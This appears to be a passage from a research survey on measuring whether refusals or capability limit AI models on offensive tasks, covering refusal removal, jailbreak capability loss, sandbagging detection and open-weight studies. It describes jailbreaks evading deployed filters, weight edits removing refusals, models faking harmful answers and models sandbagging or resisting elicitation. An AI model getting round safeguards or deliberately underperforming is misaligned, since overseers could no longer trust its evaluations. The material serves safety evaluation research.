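AgentHarm offers a simpler hint, which tells the agent which tool to use first. It also has harder versions of each task that leave out some details. Even a small hint can change a model's willingness to do a task as well as its chance of succeeding, so testers should record refusals separately at every level of help.

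Hints can also show which users would gain most from removing a model's refusals. If the model succeeds only after someone supplies the plan, removing its refusals would mainly help experts who can write one.

### A worked example

The results below are invented and cover 100 offensive tasks and 100 matched harmless ones. To keep the example simple, they include no filter interventions or partial answers.

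| | Ordinary model | Refusals reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tasks refused | 60 | 5 |
| Offensive tasks attempted | 40 | 95 |
| Offensive tasks completed | 8 | 19 |
| Success rate per attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 22 | 21 |

The ordinary model refused 60 of the 100 offensive tasks and succeeded at only 8 of the 40 it attempted. At that success rate, attempting the 60 refused tasks would add only about 12 successes and leave about 80 failures. This suggests that the model is mainly capability-bound, even though refusals make up 65 per cent of its 92 failures.

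The run with reduced refusals confirms the forecast. The model attempted 55 more tasks and completed 11 more, again 20 per cent. It also completed about as many harmless tasks as before, so the modification does not seem to have damaged it much. The harmful tasks are therefore capability-bound for this model.

The harmless tasks also help explain the low success rate on the offensive ones. The model completed 22 per cent of the harmless tasks and succeeded in 20 per cent of its attempts at offensive ones, so it was probably making a real effort at both. If it had completed 60 per cent of the harmless tasks, the testers would have had to ask whether the offensive tasks were harder or the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming while appearing to try).

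How testers classify partial answers can change the forecast. Suppose that 10 of the 40 attempts were partial answers that avoided the dangerous step. The ordinary model then completed 8 tasks in 30 real attempts, a success rate of 27 per cent. If it succeeded at that rate on the other 70 tasks, it would add about 19 successes instead of 12. Testers should therefore decide how to classify such answers before they see the results.

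### Uncertainty in paired results

The totals of 8 and 19 are not enough to calculate the uncertainty of the gain, because they do not show which tasks changed. Suppose the model completed 6 tasks in both runs, 2 only in the ordinary run and 13 only with reduced refusals. With g tasks gained, l tasks lost and n tasks in all, the gain and its standard error (the typical size of its random error) are

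gain = (g − l) / n

standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n

Here the gain is 11 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.7, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 18 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would have widened the interval to about 2 to 20. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing paired differences and their standard errors when two models answer the same questions.

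McNemar's test checks whether chance could plausibly explain the gains and losses. It uses only the tasks whose outcomes differ between the two runs, here 13 gains and 2 losses. For small samples, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) favours the mid-p version over the traditional exact test, which is too cautious. The mid-p value here is about 0.004, so chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split.

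The conclusion that the tasks are capability-bound depends on the success rate per attempt, which is uncertain. With 8 successes in 40 attempts, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 10 to 35 per cent, so the forecast of 12 recovered tasks could range from 6 to 21. The 95 attempts with reduced refusals narrow the interval to between 13 and 29 per cent, and even at 29 per cent the model would fail at most of the tasks it attempts.

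The result on the harmless tasks is less certain. If the modified model failed 3 tasks that the original solved and solved 2 that the original failed, the change is −1 point, with an interval from about −5.4 to +3.4, so the modification could have eliminated almost a quarter of the original 22 successes. To show that a modification does no important damage, testers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, then check that the whole interval stays within that limit. With a limit of 5 points, this experiment narrowly fails to show that. With 400 harmless tasks and the same proportions of gains and losses, the interval would run from −3.2 to +1.2, and the modification would pass.

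These calculations assume 100 separate tasks. Five runs of each of 20 tasks would also produce 100 results, but runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that standard errors that account for this can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. An error three times as large would widen the interval for the gain in the example to between −11 and +33 points, and the experiment would no longer show that removing refusals had helped.

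Repeated runs are still useful if testers average the results for each task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that combining these averages with paired comparisons can greatly reduce the smallest difference a test can detect. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but it can't make up for having too few different tasks.

### Interpreting the pattern of results

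Isaac and Gervais set out rules for what a researcher may claim from each pattern of results. They wrote the rules for authorised security work, where a rise in success is welcome. In a study of misuse, the same rise means the model has become more useful to an attacker.

| Result | What a researcher may conclude |
|---|---|
| Refusals fall, but success does not change | The removal reduced refusals and nothing more |
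| Refusals fall, success rises and general ability holds | The model became more useful for the authorised tasks |
| Refusals fall and so does general ability | The removal did damage, and refusal and skill may be entangled |
| Refusals fall and the model complies with more harmful requests outside the authorised tasks | The removal increased the scope for misuse |
| Changing the request and changing the model have different effects | The two methods are distinct and need separate tests |
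| A random edit has the same effect as the targeted one | The effect is not specific to refusal, so the targeted edit is not validated |

Several rows can apply to one experiment. If success stays level while refusals fall, the task may be capability-bound, but the model may instead be making more attempts while losing skill. The test of general ability helps distinguish these cases. The fourth row requires many requests outside the authorised tasks. Isaac and Gervais used only 10 in their main test, so a single answer changed a model's result by 10 percentage points.

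The rules also don't account for the size of a change. The worked example fits the second row because refusals fell, success rose and the harmless score barely moved. A model whose success rose from 8 to 90 per cent would fit the same row, although its tasks would be willingness-bound. A researcher still needs the success rate per attempt to tell the two cases apart.

### Whether to count, exclude or rerun refused runs

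In the worked example, the ordinary model scores 8 per cent if testers count refusals as failures and 20 per cent if they exclude them. The lower score is the right one for judging what a user gets from the model as released, and the higher one for judging how often its attempts succeed, though the higher score covers only the tasks that the model accepted.

How the testers score refusals also changes what a comparison shows. If they count refusals as failures, the score rises from 8 to 19 per cent when they reduce the model's refusals, which shows that the attacker gains something. If they exclude refusals, the score stays at 20 per cent, which shows that the model has not become more skilled.

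Rerunning refused requests is sensible when refusals are rare and random. Yang and colleagues did this instead of counting refusals as failures of skill, and it hardly affected their scores because only 6 of 648 runs in the exploit-writing stages involved a refusal. With 60 refusals in 100 tasks, rerunning would affect the scores much more, and repeating each request until the model agreed would hide the high refusal rate from anyone who saw only the final score.

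The safest practice is to publish the overall score alongside the refusal rate and the score on runs without a refusal, as Princeton's leaderboard page *AgentHarm Benchmark* does. Testers who rerun a request should also publish the original run's outcome.

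## Capability loss and hidden underperformance that distort the comparison

After testers remove a model's refusals, it can still fail at a task it had the skill to complete. The removal may have damaged the model or made the request harder to follow, which is capability loss. The model may also be sandbagging, which means underperforming while appearing to try. Either kind of failure can make a willingness-bound task look capability-bound.

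### Large losses in older models

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured capability loss on harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, through instructions or further training, and then tried eight ways of getting the answers anyway. The original models had answered the same questions freely, so the researchers knew how well each could do. They defined the loss as

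loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

and counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so remaining refusals did not lower its score.

The worst result was in grade-school mathematics, where the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 originally solved 94 per cent of the problems. One jailbreak cut that accuracy by 91 per cent, to about 8 per cent. A tester who saw only the jailbroken model's answers would conclude that it was very bad at simple word problems.

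Other methods, including retraining the model to answer, caused almost no loss of capability. The model had therefore kept its skill while it was refusing, and the larger losses came from the jailbreaks themselves. A method's success at getting answers was also a poor predictor of their quality.

For most methods, the loss was about as high in the more capable versions of Llama 3.1, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, as in the version with 8 billion. To test a model's existing refusals, Nikolić and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku mathematics problems reworded to sound harmful. The model lost up to 26 per cent of the accuracy it had on similar problems about unicorns and magic potions.

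### Smaller losses in newer models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on newer models, using five multiple-choice benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning. The average relative loss in performance was 33.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, and 7.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting, which lets it reason at length before answering.

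| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, accuracy before and after | Loss | Opus 4.6, accuracy before and after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 → 39.1 | 39% | 92.4 → 87.3 | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (hazard-related biology) | 82.2 → 55.1 | 33% | 89.9 → 87.8 | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 → 32.7 | 32% | 71.9 → 67.4 | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 → 37.5 | 30% | 66.7 → 66.7 | 0% |
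| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6 → 39.7 | 31% | 97.0 → 73.2 | 25% |

Most of the remaining loss in Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning questions. Without them, its average loss would be about 3.5 per cent. On those questions, long thinking raised the model's accuracy from 76 to 97 per cent without a jailbreak, but only from 63 to 73 per cent with one.

### Why the two studies disagree

The 91 per cent figure is the worst result of eight methods, while the 7.7 per cent figure is an average over 28 methods and five benchmarks, so the two are not directly comparable. The real disagreement is about whether more capable models lose less capability.

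The choice of models probably explains part of it. Nikolić and colleagues compared sizes of Llama from one generation, and the two largest originally had similar scores, 79 and 83 per cent on the biology questions and 94 and 95 per cent on the grade-school mathematics. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested differed much more in skill, so a trend was easier to see. In their transcripts, the weakest model often failed to make sense of the altered request and so never reasoned about the question, which may help explain the trend.

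The tasks differed too. Zhu and colleagues did not test mathematics, but they found larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning. Their models lost an average of 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering raised ordinary accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and 12.0 per cent on WMDP Bio, where it added only about 1 point. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from five benchmarks that also differ in subject and length. Nikolić and colleagues found no larger loss on harder mathematics problems, perhaps because even the grade-school problems take several steps.

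Capability loss also depends on the jailbreak method. In the older study, the methods that caused the largest losses changed the request substantially. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question, with and without the jailbreak, and counted the best result each time. A determined attacker would also look for the best wording, and using a single fixed wording would have understated the model's remaining capability by several points for most jailbreaks.

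An average over 28 jailbreaks may overstate how much capability a well-resourced attacker loses, because attackers can choose which jailbreak to use. On three models, one of the 28 got past Anthropic's deployed filter for 92 to 100 per cent of a set of harmful biology requests, and it reduced accuracy on the harmless benchmarks by less than 5 per cent. Most of the others do not get past the current filters.

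Losses may be larger on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 thirty open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. It scored 58.6 per cent on average without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks cut that score by an average of 40 per cent, to about 35. The same model lost 8 to 15 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. If scores on an offensive task fell as far as they did on the biology tasks, testers could wrongly conclude that the model fails most of the time at something it can usually do.

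Zhu and colleagues call the 40 per cent loss preliminary. The loss ranged from 1.7 to 75.6 per cent depending on the jailbreak, and the agents often followed the altered instructions for only part of a task. A more skilled attacker might also adapt the methods better.

Both studies used harmless questions as stand-ins for harmful ones, and Zhu and colleagues say they assume that the losses carry over to harmful questions. Harmless questions show how much a jailbreak impairs a model, but a model might also give weaker answers to requests it recognises as dangerous, which these questions would not detect.

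### Side effects of editing weights

Removing refusals by changing a model's weights leaves the request unchanged, but it can still damage the model. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared several ways of doing this on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The change in accuracy on grade-school mathematics ranged from +1.51 to −18.81 percentage points, depending on the method and the model. The largest gain is close to the test's standard error of about 1.3 points, but the largest drop was over a quarter of that model's original accuracy. Two of the methods lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average across three models. Mathematics was more sensitive to the edits than general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

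An edit can also change a model's judgement on tasks it never refused. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) collected 21,600 decisions from edited and unedited versions of two models asked to predict whether Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall. Given the same evidence, the edited version predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for a Gemma model and 7.4 for a Qwen model. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen.

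None of the versions showed any skill at predicting the market, and the edits barely affected how well the models followed instructions. An ordinary test of ability could therefore have missed the change. However, the paper is a draft by a single researcher and does not compare the edits with a sham edit.

### Answers that only look helpful

Some models respond to a harmful request with an answer that sounds dangerous but contains deliberate errors. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports tests of more than 80 models, each given harmful requests and an explicit choice to refuse, comply or fake an answer, with examples of all three. Many models often faked answers, while others, such as GPT-5, almost never did. The rate varied widely even within model families, and the researchers found no clear cause. Because they had spelled out the options,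 these rates don't show how often models fake answers in ordinary use.

In a second test, the researchers told the models to fake harmful answers and scored the results with eight automatic graders. Every grader rated some of the fakes as genuine, including StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues designed to assess quality as well as compliance. More capable models produced more convincing fakes.

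*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* distinguishes this behaviour from sandbagging because the model deceives a malicious user, whereas a sandbagging model deceives an evaluator about what it can do. Both can make a model look less capable in a test. If testers run a deliberately broken program, they will record its failure as a lack of skill. If they knew the errors were deliberate, they would class the answer as a disguised refusal, which lowers the attempt rate w but not the success rate c.

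### Why removing refusals can leave sandbagging in place

Refusal-removal methods usually target recognisable refusals. A sandbagged answer already looks like compliance, so these methods may leave it unchanged. A helpful-only model can still sandbag for the same reason.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black et al. (2025) tested refusal removal on two models that their colleagues had secretly trained to underperform. Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals almost to zero but recovered none of the hidden performance, and scores on most tasks fell. A tester who saw the models comply but score poorly could easily have called the tasks capability-bound.

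Some earlier experiments did recover hidden performance this way. Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training examples much closer to the test tasks, so the examples may have taught the models to do the tasks as well as to comply.

A scheming model might sandbag, but a developer could also train a model to do badly on safety tests, or accidentally cause this with a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. Taylor and colleagues doubt that current models could reliably sandbag undetected unless someone trained them to, though they can't rule it out. Most of the experimental evidence therefore comes from models that researchers trained or told to underperform.

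### Recovering hidden abilities by training

Researchers studying sandbagging need a model whose true ability they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to imitate a much weaker one unless the request contained a password. The strong performance returned when the password was included, which showed that the models still had the ability. The researchers then tried to recover it without the password.

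Training on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less, however many the researchers used. Rewarding the model for better answers could still recover most of the hidden performance when the researchers had only poor demonstrations, if they could recognise good answers and the demonstrations were not too poor.

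Taylor and colleagues confirmed the main result on a larger model. One correct demonstration of a task fully restored performance on that task in both of their sandbagging models. The effect on other tasks depended on how the model sandbagged. Their model Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and training it on one usually improved the others. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, and training it on other tasks did not improve its performance on them. Testers who suspect sandbagging on offensive tasks may therefore need a correct solution to a task of the same kind, which is hard to get when the model's hidden skill exceeds their own.

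These successes may also be due more to the test models than to the method. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that hidden abilities are easy to recover from password-locked models, and presents models trained to resist recovery, first by prompting and then by further training. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained models that resisted attempts to recover their abilities by reinforcement learning (training by reward) in biosecurity and AI research tasks, but still performed well on related tasks.

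### Detecting sandbagging

Detecting sandbagging has proved harder than removing it. Taylor and colleagues gave a team of evaluators five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead the team. The team spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. In a second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two correctly. Training sometimes improved honest models too, by 10 percentage points in one case, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. With so few models and one team, the experiment can't give a general detection rate.

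Transcripts showed little because Cedar made the same mistakes as a real weaker model. Probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity, did better. They gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the evaluators did not trust them enough to rely on them. More recently, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probe results vary between models and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

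Evaluators can check for deliberate underperformance on multiple-choice tests by looking for scores below chance, since a model that can identify the correct answers and avoids them should do worse than guessing. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), this check failed on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, even though the researchers had openly told them to underperform. One Llama model instead chose option E more often, by about 21 percentage points. A simple comparison of answer positions would have revealed that shift, though a more capable model might underperform in a different way.

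Asking a model whether it has sandbagged is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a test in which 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging were put to ordinary models not known to sandbag. Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed on six questions and Llama 3.3 70B on three, including one about capture-the-flag tasks. Three other models made no false confessions.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports more success with a component trained to make models describe behaviour they have learned. When it was applied to the two sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues built, 33.0 per cent of responses contained claims of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that did not sandbag. A single claim is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. If one model in ten were sandbagging, it would raise the probability that a given model was sandbagging from 10 to about 19 per cent.

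### Honest early abandonment

An agent may also stop early because it has run out of ideas or wrongly treats an error as final. Its score then understates what it could do with more persistence, even though it isn't concealing anything. A user can sometimes get further by telling it to continue.

Testers can mistake ordinary weakness for sandbagging. One of the honest models in the auditing game was a small Llama model that Taylor and colleagues had padded to look larger without making it more capable. The evaluators expected more from a model of its apparent size, and they grew suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had already failed.

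Encouragement alone can't show whether an agent gives up easily or is holding back, because changes of prompt sometimes improved honest models more than Cedar. Harmless tasks of the same difficulty are more informative. An agent that gives up easily should give up on those too, whereas one that holds back only on dangerous work should finish them. An agent that sandbags on every test would still look like one that gives up easily.

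### The direction of each error

Capability loss and sandbagging both make c look too low when testers judge attempts by their outcome. Suppose that removing refusals destroys a fraction d of the model's successes, and that the model deliberately fails a fraction s of its attempts. If the two are independent, then

measured success rate = c × (1 − d) × (1 − s)

With c = 0.60, d = 0.20 and s = 0.25, the measured success rate is 36 per cent. The task looks capability-bound because the model fails most of its attempts, but an undamaged model making a full effort would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Early abandonment lowers the estimate in the same way.

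A grader that accepts convincing fakes raises the estimate instead, because it counts deliberate failures as successes. In this example it would add 25 points, giving an estimate of 61 per cent, which is nearly right only by coincidence. For a task with c = 0.02, the estimate would be about 26 per cent, making a task far beyond the model's ability look achievable.

Training a model to reveal hidden skill can also make the estimate too high. Oak did 13 percentage points better on the capture-the-flag exercises when given its password, but about 35 points better after training on one demonstration, so the training did more than undo the sandbagging.

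The reduced success rate is still accurate for an attacker whose only jailbreak lowers the model's capability by the same amount, but it is too low for anyone with a less damaging method. Testers can estimate d from harmless tasks, but they can't estimate s that way if the model underperforms only on dangerous ones. Unless they can rule out sandbagging, a low success rate is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

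## Experiments on open-weight models with refusals removed

Open-weight models are well suited to testing what refusals prevent, because researchers can change a model's weights and then repeat the same requests. In four such studies, the effect of removing refusals on success rates ranged from a gain of 97 percentage points to a small loss. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to 2026 open-weight models, but the reasons the effects differed still apply.

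### Adding a known flaw to safe code

Carleo and colleagues removed refusals for a defensive purpose. They wanted accurately labelled examples for training software that detects security flaws, because between 20 and 71 per cent of the labels in existing collections of real code are wrong. They took programs that they had checked were safe and asked a model to add SQL injection, a common flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. They therefore knew what each altered program should contain.

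The researchers used 20 long web applications and 50 short programs, all in Python. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's programming model. Each model received every request, in the same words, three times before a weight edit removed its refusals and three times afterwards. Three automatic checkers searched the 1,260 answers for the flaw, and two of the researchers read every answer that any checker flagged.

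| Model (parameters) | Programs | Refused before | Flaw produced before | Flaw produced after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | long | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion | short | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion | long | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion | short | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 billion | long | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14 billion | short | 100% | 0% | 97% |

The task was willingness-bound for the largest model throughout, but for the middle one only on long programs. Once refusals were removed, the two models did about equally well on long programs. The earlier difference between 22 and 0 per cent therefore reflected how often each model refused rather than its skill.

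The results for the 7-billion-parameter model test the formula S = w × c on long and short programs. On the long programs, the formula predicted a success rate of 81 per cent after removal and the measured rate was 90, but the prediction was based on only 16 attempts. The prediction for the short programs is firmer, because the model had attempted 143 of 150 requests before removal and succeeded 141 times. The formula predicted 99 per cent after removal, but the measured rate was only 89.

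The edit therefore seems to have reduced the model's success rate on short programs by about a tenth, while the refusals it removed had blocked only a twentieth of the requests. Someone who wanted the flaw would have done slightly better with the original model. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the edited model's results varied by about 6 points between runs and the 150 answers cover only 50 different programs.

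Carleo and colleagues conclude that the edit removes refusals without changing the model's underlying ability. They note that at least 93 per cent of the edited models' answers were valid code, and that the 7-billion-parameter model's results on the long programs roughly match its earlier success rate per attempt. But the results on short programs fit a small loss of capability better. The researchers also accepted an edited model only if it passed a check of its refusals and fluency, and otherwise repeated the edit with different settings, so the results describe only removals that went well. They did not include a sham edit for comparison.

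The smallest model's failures seem to come from a lack of skill. It often copied the safe program and added a comment about the flaw, or changed an unrelated part and left the database query unchanged. It had understood the request but could not make the change in the right place. When asked for safe code, the same model reliably wrote safe queries. Carleo and colleagues suggest that it had seen so many safe examples in training that it could not easily depart from them.

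The success rates are probably too low, because the researchers read only answers that at least one checker had flagged and would have missed any flaw that all three overlooked. The checkers also disagreed often. At least one flagged 473 of the 630 answers from the edited models, but all three agreed on only 71 of those, so most of the verdicts depended on the two human readers.

The study covers one flaw, one programming language and one family of models. The models ran in a compressed form, which may have reduced the smallest one's performance most. In an informal trial, a DeepSeek model did not refuse such requests, so there were no refusals to remove. The task is also much easier than an attack, because introductory textbooks cover SQL injection and the request named the flaw and described the change to make. A model that can weaken a program on instruction may still be unable to find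 an unknown flaw in someone else's software, so the 88 per cent result is weak evidence of how well it would write exploits.

### Defensive tasks for very small models

Isaac and Gervais tested whether removing refusals would make models more useful for legitimate security work. They gave three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, 30 defensive tasks that involved classifying reported flaws, explaining security updates and repairing unsafe code. The models also answered 20 general questions and 10 plainly harmful requests. The scores below are averages for the three models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

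| Version of the models | Security score | Security refusals | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random edit | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Edit targeting refusal | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Training on harmless general material | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Training on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Training to suppress refusals | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

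Removing refusals could not have helped much with the defensive tasks. The unmodified models refused 17 per cent of these tasks and averaged 0.46. If they had done as well on the refused tasks as on the rest, their average would have risen only to about 0.55 (0.46 / 0.83). The refusal edit removed only about a third of the refusals and raised the average to 0.50.

The targeted edit had a much larger effect on the harmful requests, raising unsafe compliance from 3 to 14 of the 30 answers, while the random edit left it at 3. The targeted edit did suppress refusals, but mostly of requests that the models had good reason to refuse, since it reduced refusals of the defensive tasks only as much as the random edit did.

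Unsafe compliance measures only willingness. The scoring software counted an answer as unsafe if the model did not refuse and wrote something that read like instructions. Nobody checked whether the instructions would work, and many probably wouldn't, because the models were so small.

Training on security tasks had by far the largest effect on the security score. The 240 training examples were separate from the test and did not target refusals, but the models stopped refusing the defensive tasks. Training designed to suppress refusals led to the same score, 0.87.

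The models may have learned more about security, or they may have learned to write answers that score well. The score is the share of required concepts that appear in the answer, so a model can raise it by mentioning the usual terms even if its advice is no better. Training on harmless general material raised the general score from 0.74 to 0.88, on questions that included arithmetic, logic and formatting. Models of this size are unlikely to have become much better at logic from 480 examples, so part of that gain probably came from the format of the answers, and the same may be true of the security score.

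Isaac and Gervais also ran a test that a model could not pass just by using the right vocabulary. They asked the 1.5-billion-parameter model to repair four pieces of code, then ran the results. The unmodified model passed one of the four tests, and the version with security training passed two. A version with a variant of the refusal edit also passed two, even though it averaged only 0.51 on the main test. Four tasks are far too few to show whether the gain to 0.87 reflected greater skill.

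The study's two main runs gave opposite results for the refusal edit. In a pilot with 26 of the 60 prompts, the edit lowered the security score of all three Qwen models, but in the extended run it raised their average. Much of the reversal comes from the 3-billion-parameter model's score before the edit, which was 0.61 in the pilot but only 0.39 in the extended run. Its score after the edit was nearly the same in both runs, at 0.53 and 0.54.

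The edited model therefore performed about the same both times, but the baseline changed. The full set may have included more prompts that the unmodified model refused or answered badly, although Isaac and Gervais do not explain the difference.

The average gain of 0.04 in the extended run also combines gains and a loss. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 0.15 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 0.06, so the smallest model must have lost about 0.09. The unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.60, 0.53 and 0.46 in three parts of the same study, which differed in their prompts or in the randomness of the answers. An effect of 0.04 is too small to be reliable when the baseline varies that much.

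The two large effects are more reliable. When Isaac and Gervais repeated the test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with more random answers, security training again produced a score of 0.88. The refusal edit again barely changed the security score but raised unsafe compliance from 0 to 0.53.

### Hazardous knowledge across model sizes

Dombrowski and colleagues tested a much wider range of models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They estimate dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. They call the change in this estimate when refusals are removed the safety gap. The gap widens with model size in computer security, shown below, as it does in biology. For these figures, the researchers removed refusals by further training the models on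 harmful examples. The estimates below were calculated by multiplying the published accuracy and compliance figures.

| Model (parameters) | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Estimate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 36% → 35% | 3% → 60% | 1% → 21% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 46% → 44% | 1% → 80% | under 1% → 35% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 57% → 56% | 12% → 82% | 7% → 46% |
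| Llama, 405 billion | 62% → 62% | 5% → 87% | 3% → 54% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 34% → 33% | 73% → 64% | 25% → 21% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 41% → 41% | 58% → 88% | 24% → 36% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 53% → 53% | 21% → 99% | 11% → 52% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 63% → 62% | 21% → 94% | 13% → 58% |

The gap widens with model size for different reasons in the two families. In the Llama family, refusals kept the estimate low before removal, as in biology, so the gap grew because the larger models knew more and complied more fully once modified. The small Qwen models already complied with most requests before modification. The Qwen gap grew by 29 percentage points between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and almost half of that growth came from stricter refusals in the larger model.

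A wider gap can therefore mean that a developer has improved the refusals, even if the modified model is no more dangerous. For someone who can modify the weights, the estimate after refusals are removed matters more than the gap. The smallest Qwen model had a negative gap because the extra training made it comply less often and did not improve its accuracy.

The estimate also gives models credit for guessing. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing gets about 25 per cent right. If it also complied with every dangerous request, its estimated capability would be 25 per cent, higher than that of the smallest modified Llama. One correction is to count only accuracy above chance:

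corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

With this correction, the estimate after removal rises from about 8 per cent for the smallest Llama to 43 per cent for the largest, a fivefold increase rather than the 2.6-fold one in the table. The uncorrected figures understate how fast capability grows with size, though both sets of figures rely on questions that only approximate the skill an attack needs.

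Multiplying compliance and accuracy scores from different question sets can also misstate how often a model gives correct answers if compliance depends on difficulty. Suppose half of an attacker's requests are easy, and the model complies with 90 per cent of them and gets 90 per cent of its answers right. The other half are hard, with 10 per cent compliance and 30 per cent accuracy. The averages are 50 per cent compliance and 60 per cent accuracy, so the product is 30 per cent, but the model gives a correct answer to 42 per cent of the requests. Removing refusals shrinks this error, because a model that complies with nearly everything complies with easy and hard requests at similar rates.

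The compliance score may also partly measure skill, because the StrongREJECT grader gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers. A small model that doesn't refuse but answers vaguely may therefore appear less compliant. The estimate would then count its lack of skill twice, once in the compliance score and once in accuracy.

A model's writing can also get worse with little change in its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. After training on harmful examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost only 2 points of accuracy on the security questions, but the rated quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93 to 70 per cent. For the largest Llama, quality fell less, from 97 to 92 per cent. Editing the weights to suppress refusals barely reduced the quality of the Llama models' answers, although the researchers could not apply the edit successfully to the largest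 one.

The two model families show the same broad trend, but both are from 2024 and had ordinary refusal training. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test models whose developers had tried to make refusals hard to remove. They also note that a direct test would use realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and that publishing such a test could be a security risk.

### Training an open-weight model for attack skill

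None of these three studies trained a model to carry out attacks, although a determined attacker might. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous such an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further to make it as capable as they could in biology or computer security.

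The imagined attacker has expert staff, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. For the security version, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag exercises at school, university and unclassified levels. They kept professional-level exercises for the final test. They let the model run commands and browse the web, but blocked sites that contained solutions.

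After the security training, the model's score on the professional exercises rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The score remained 3 percentage points below that of o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's services, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). These scores count an exercise as solved if the model succeeds at least once in twelve tries.

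A harder test required the models to link several steps of an attack in each of five simulated networks. No model completed any of them unaided, and OpenAI reports that none succeeded even with a rough plan as a hint. Because every model scored zero, the test can't show how the models differ or whether the training brought one of them closer to success.

Removing refusals could not raise the security scores, because the original model had never refused these tests. In the formula, w was already 1, so only a rise in c could raise the scores. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which are a normal part of security education, so gpt-oss-120b might still have refused to attempt a real attack, such as breaking into a named company.

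The failures came mostly from general weaknesses in long tasks. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, made too little use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues think training on security exercises added so little because the model had already been trained extensively to use tools. Web access did not help much either. The model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of runs, and found something useful in only 4 per cent.

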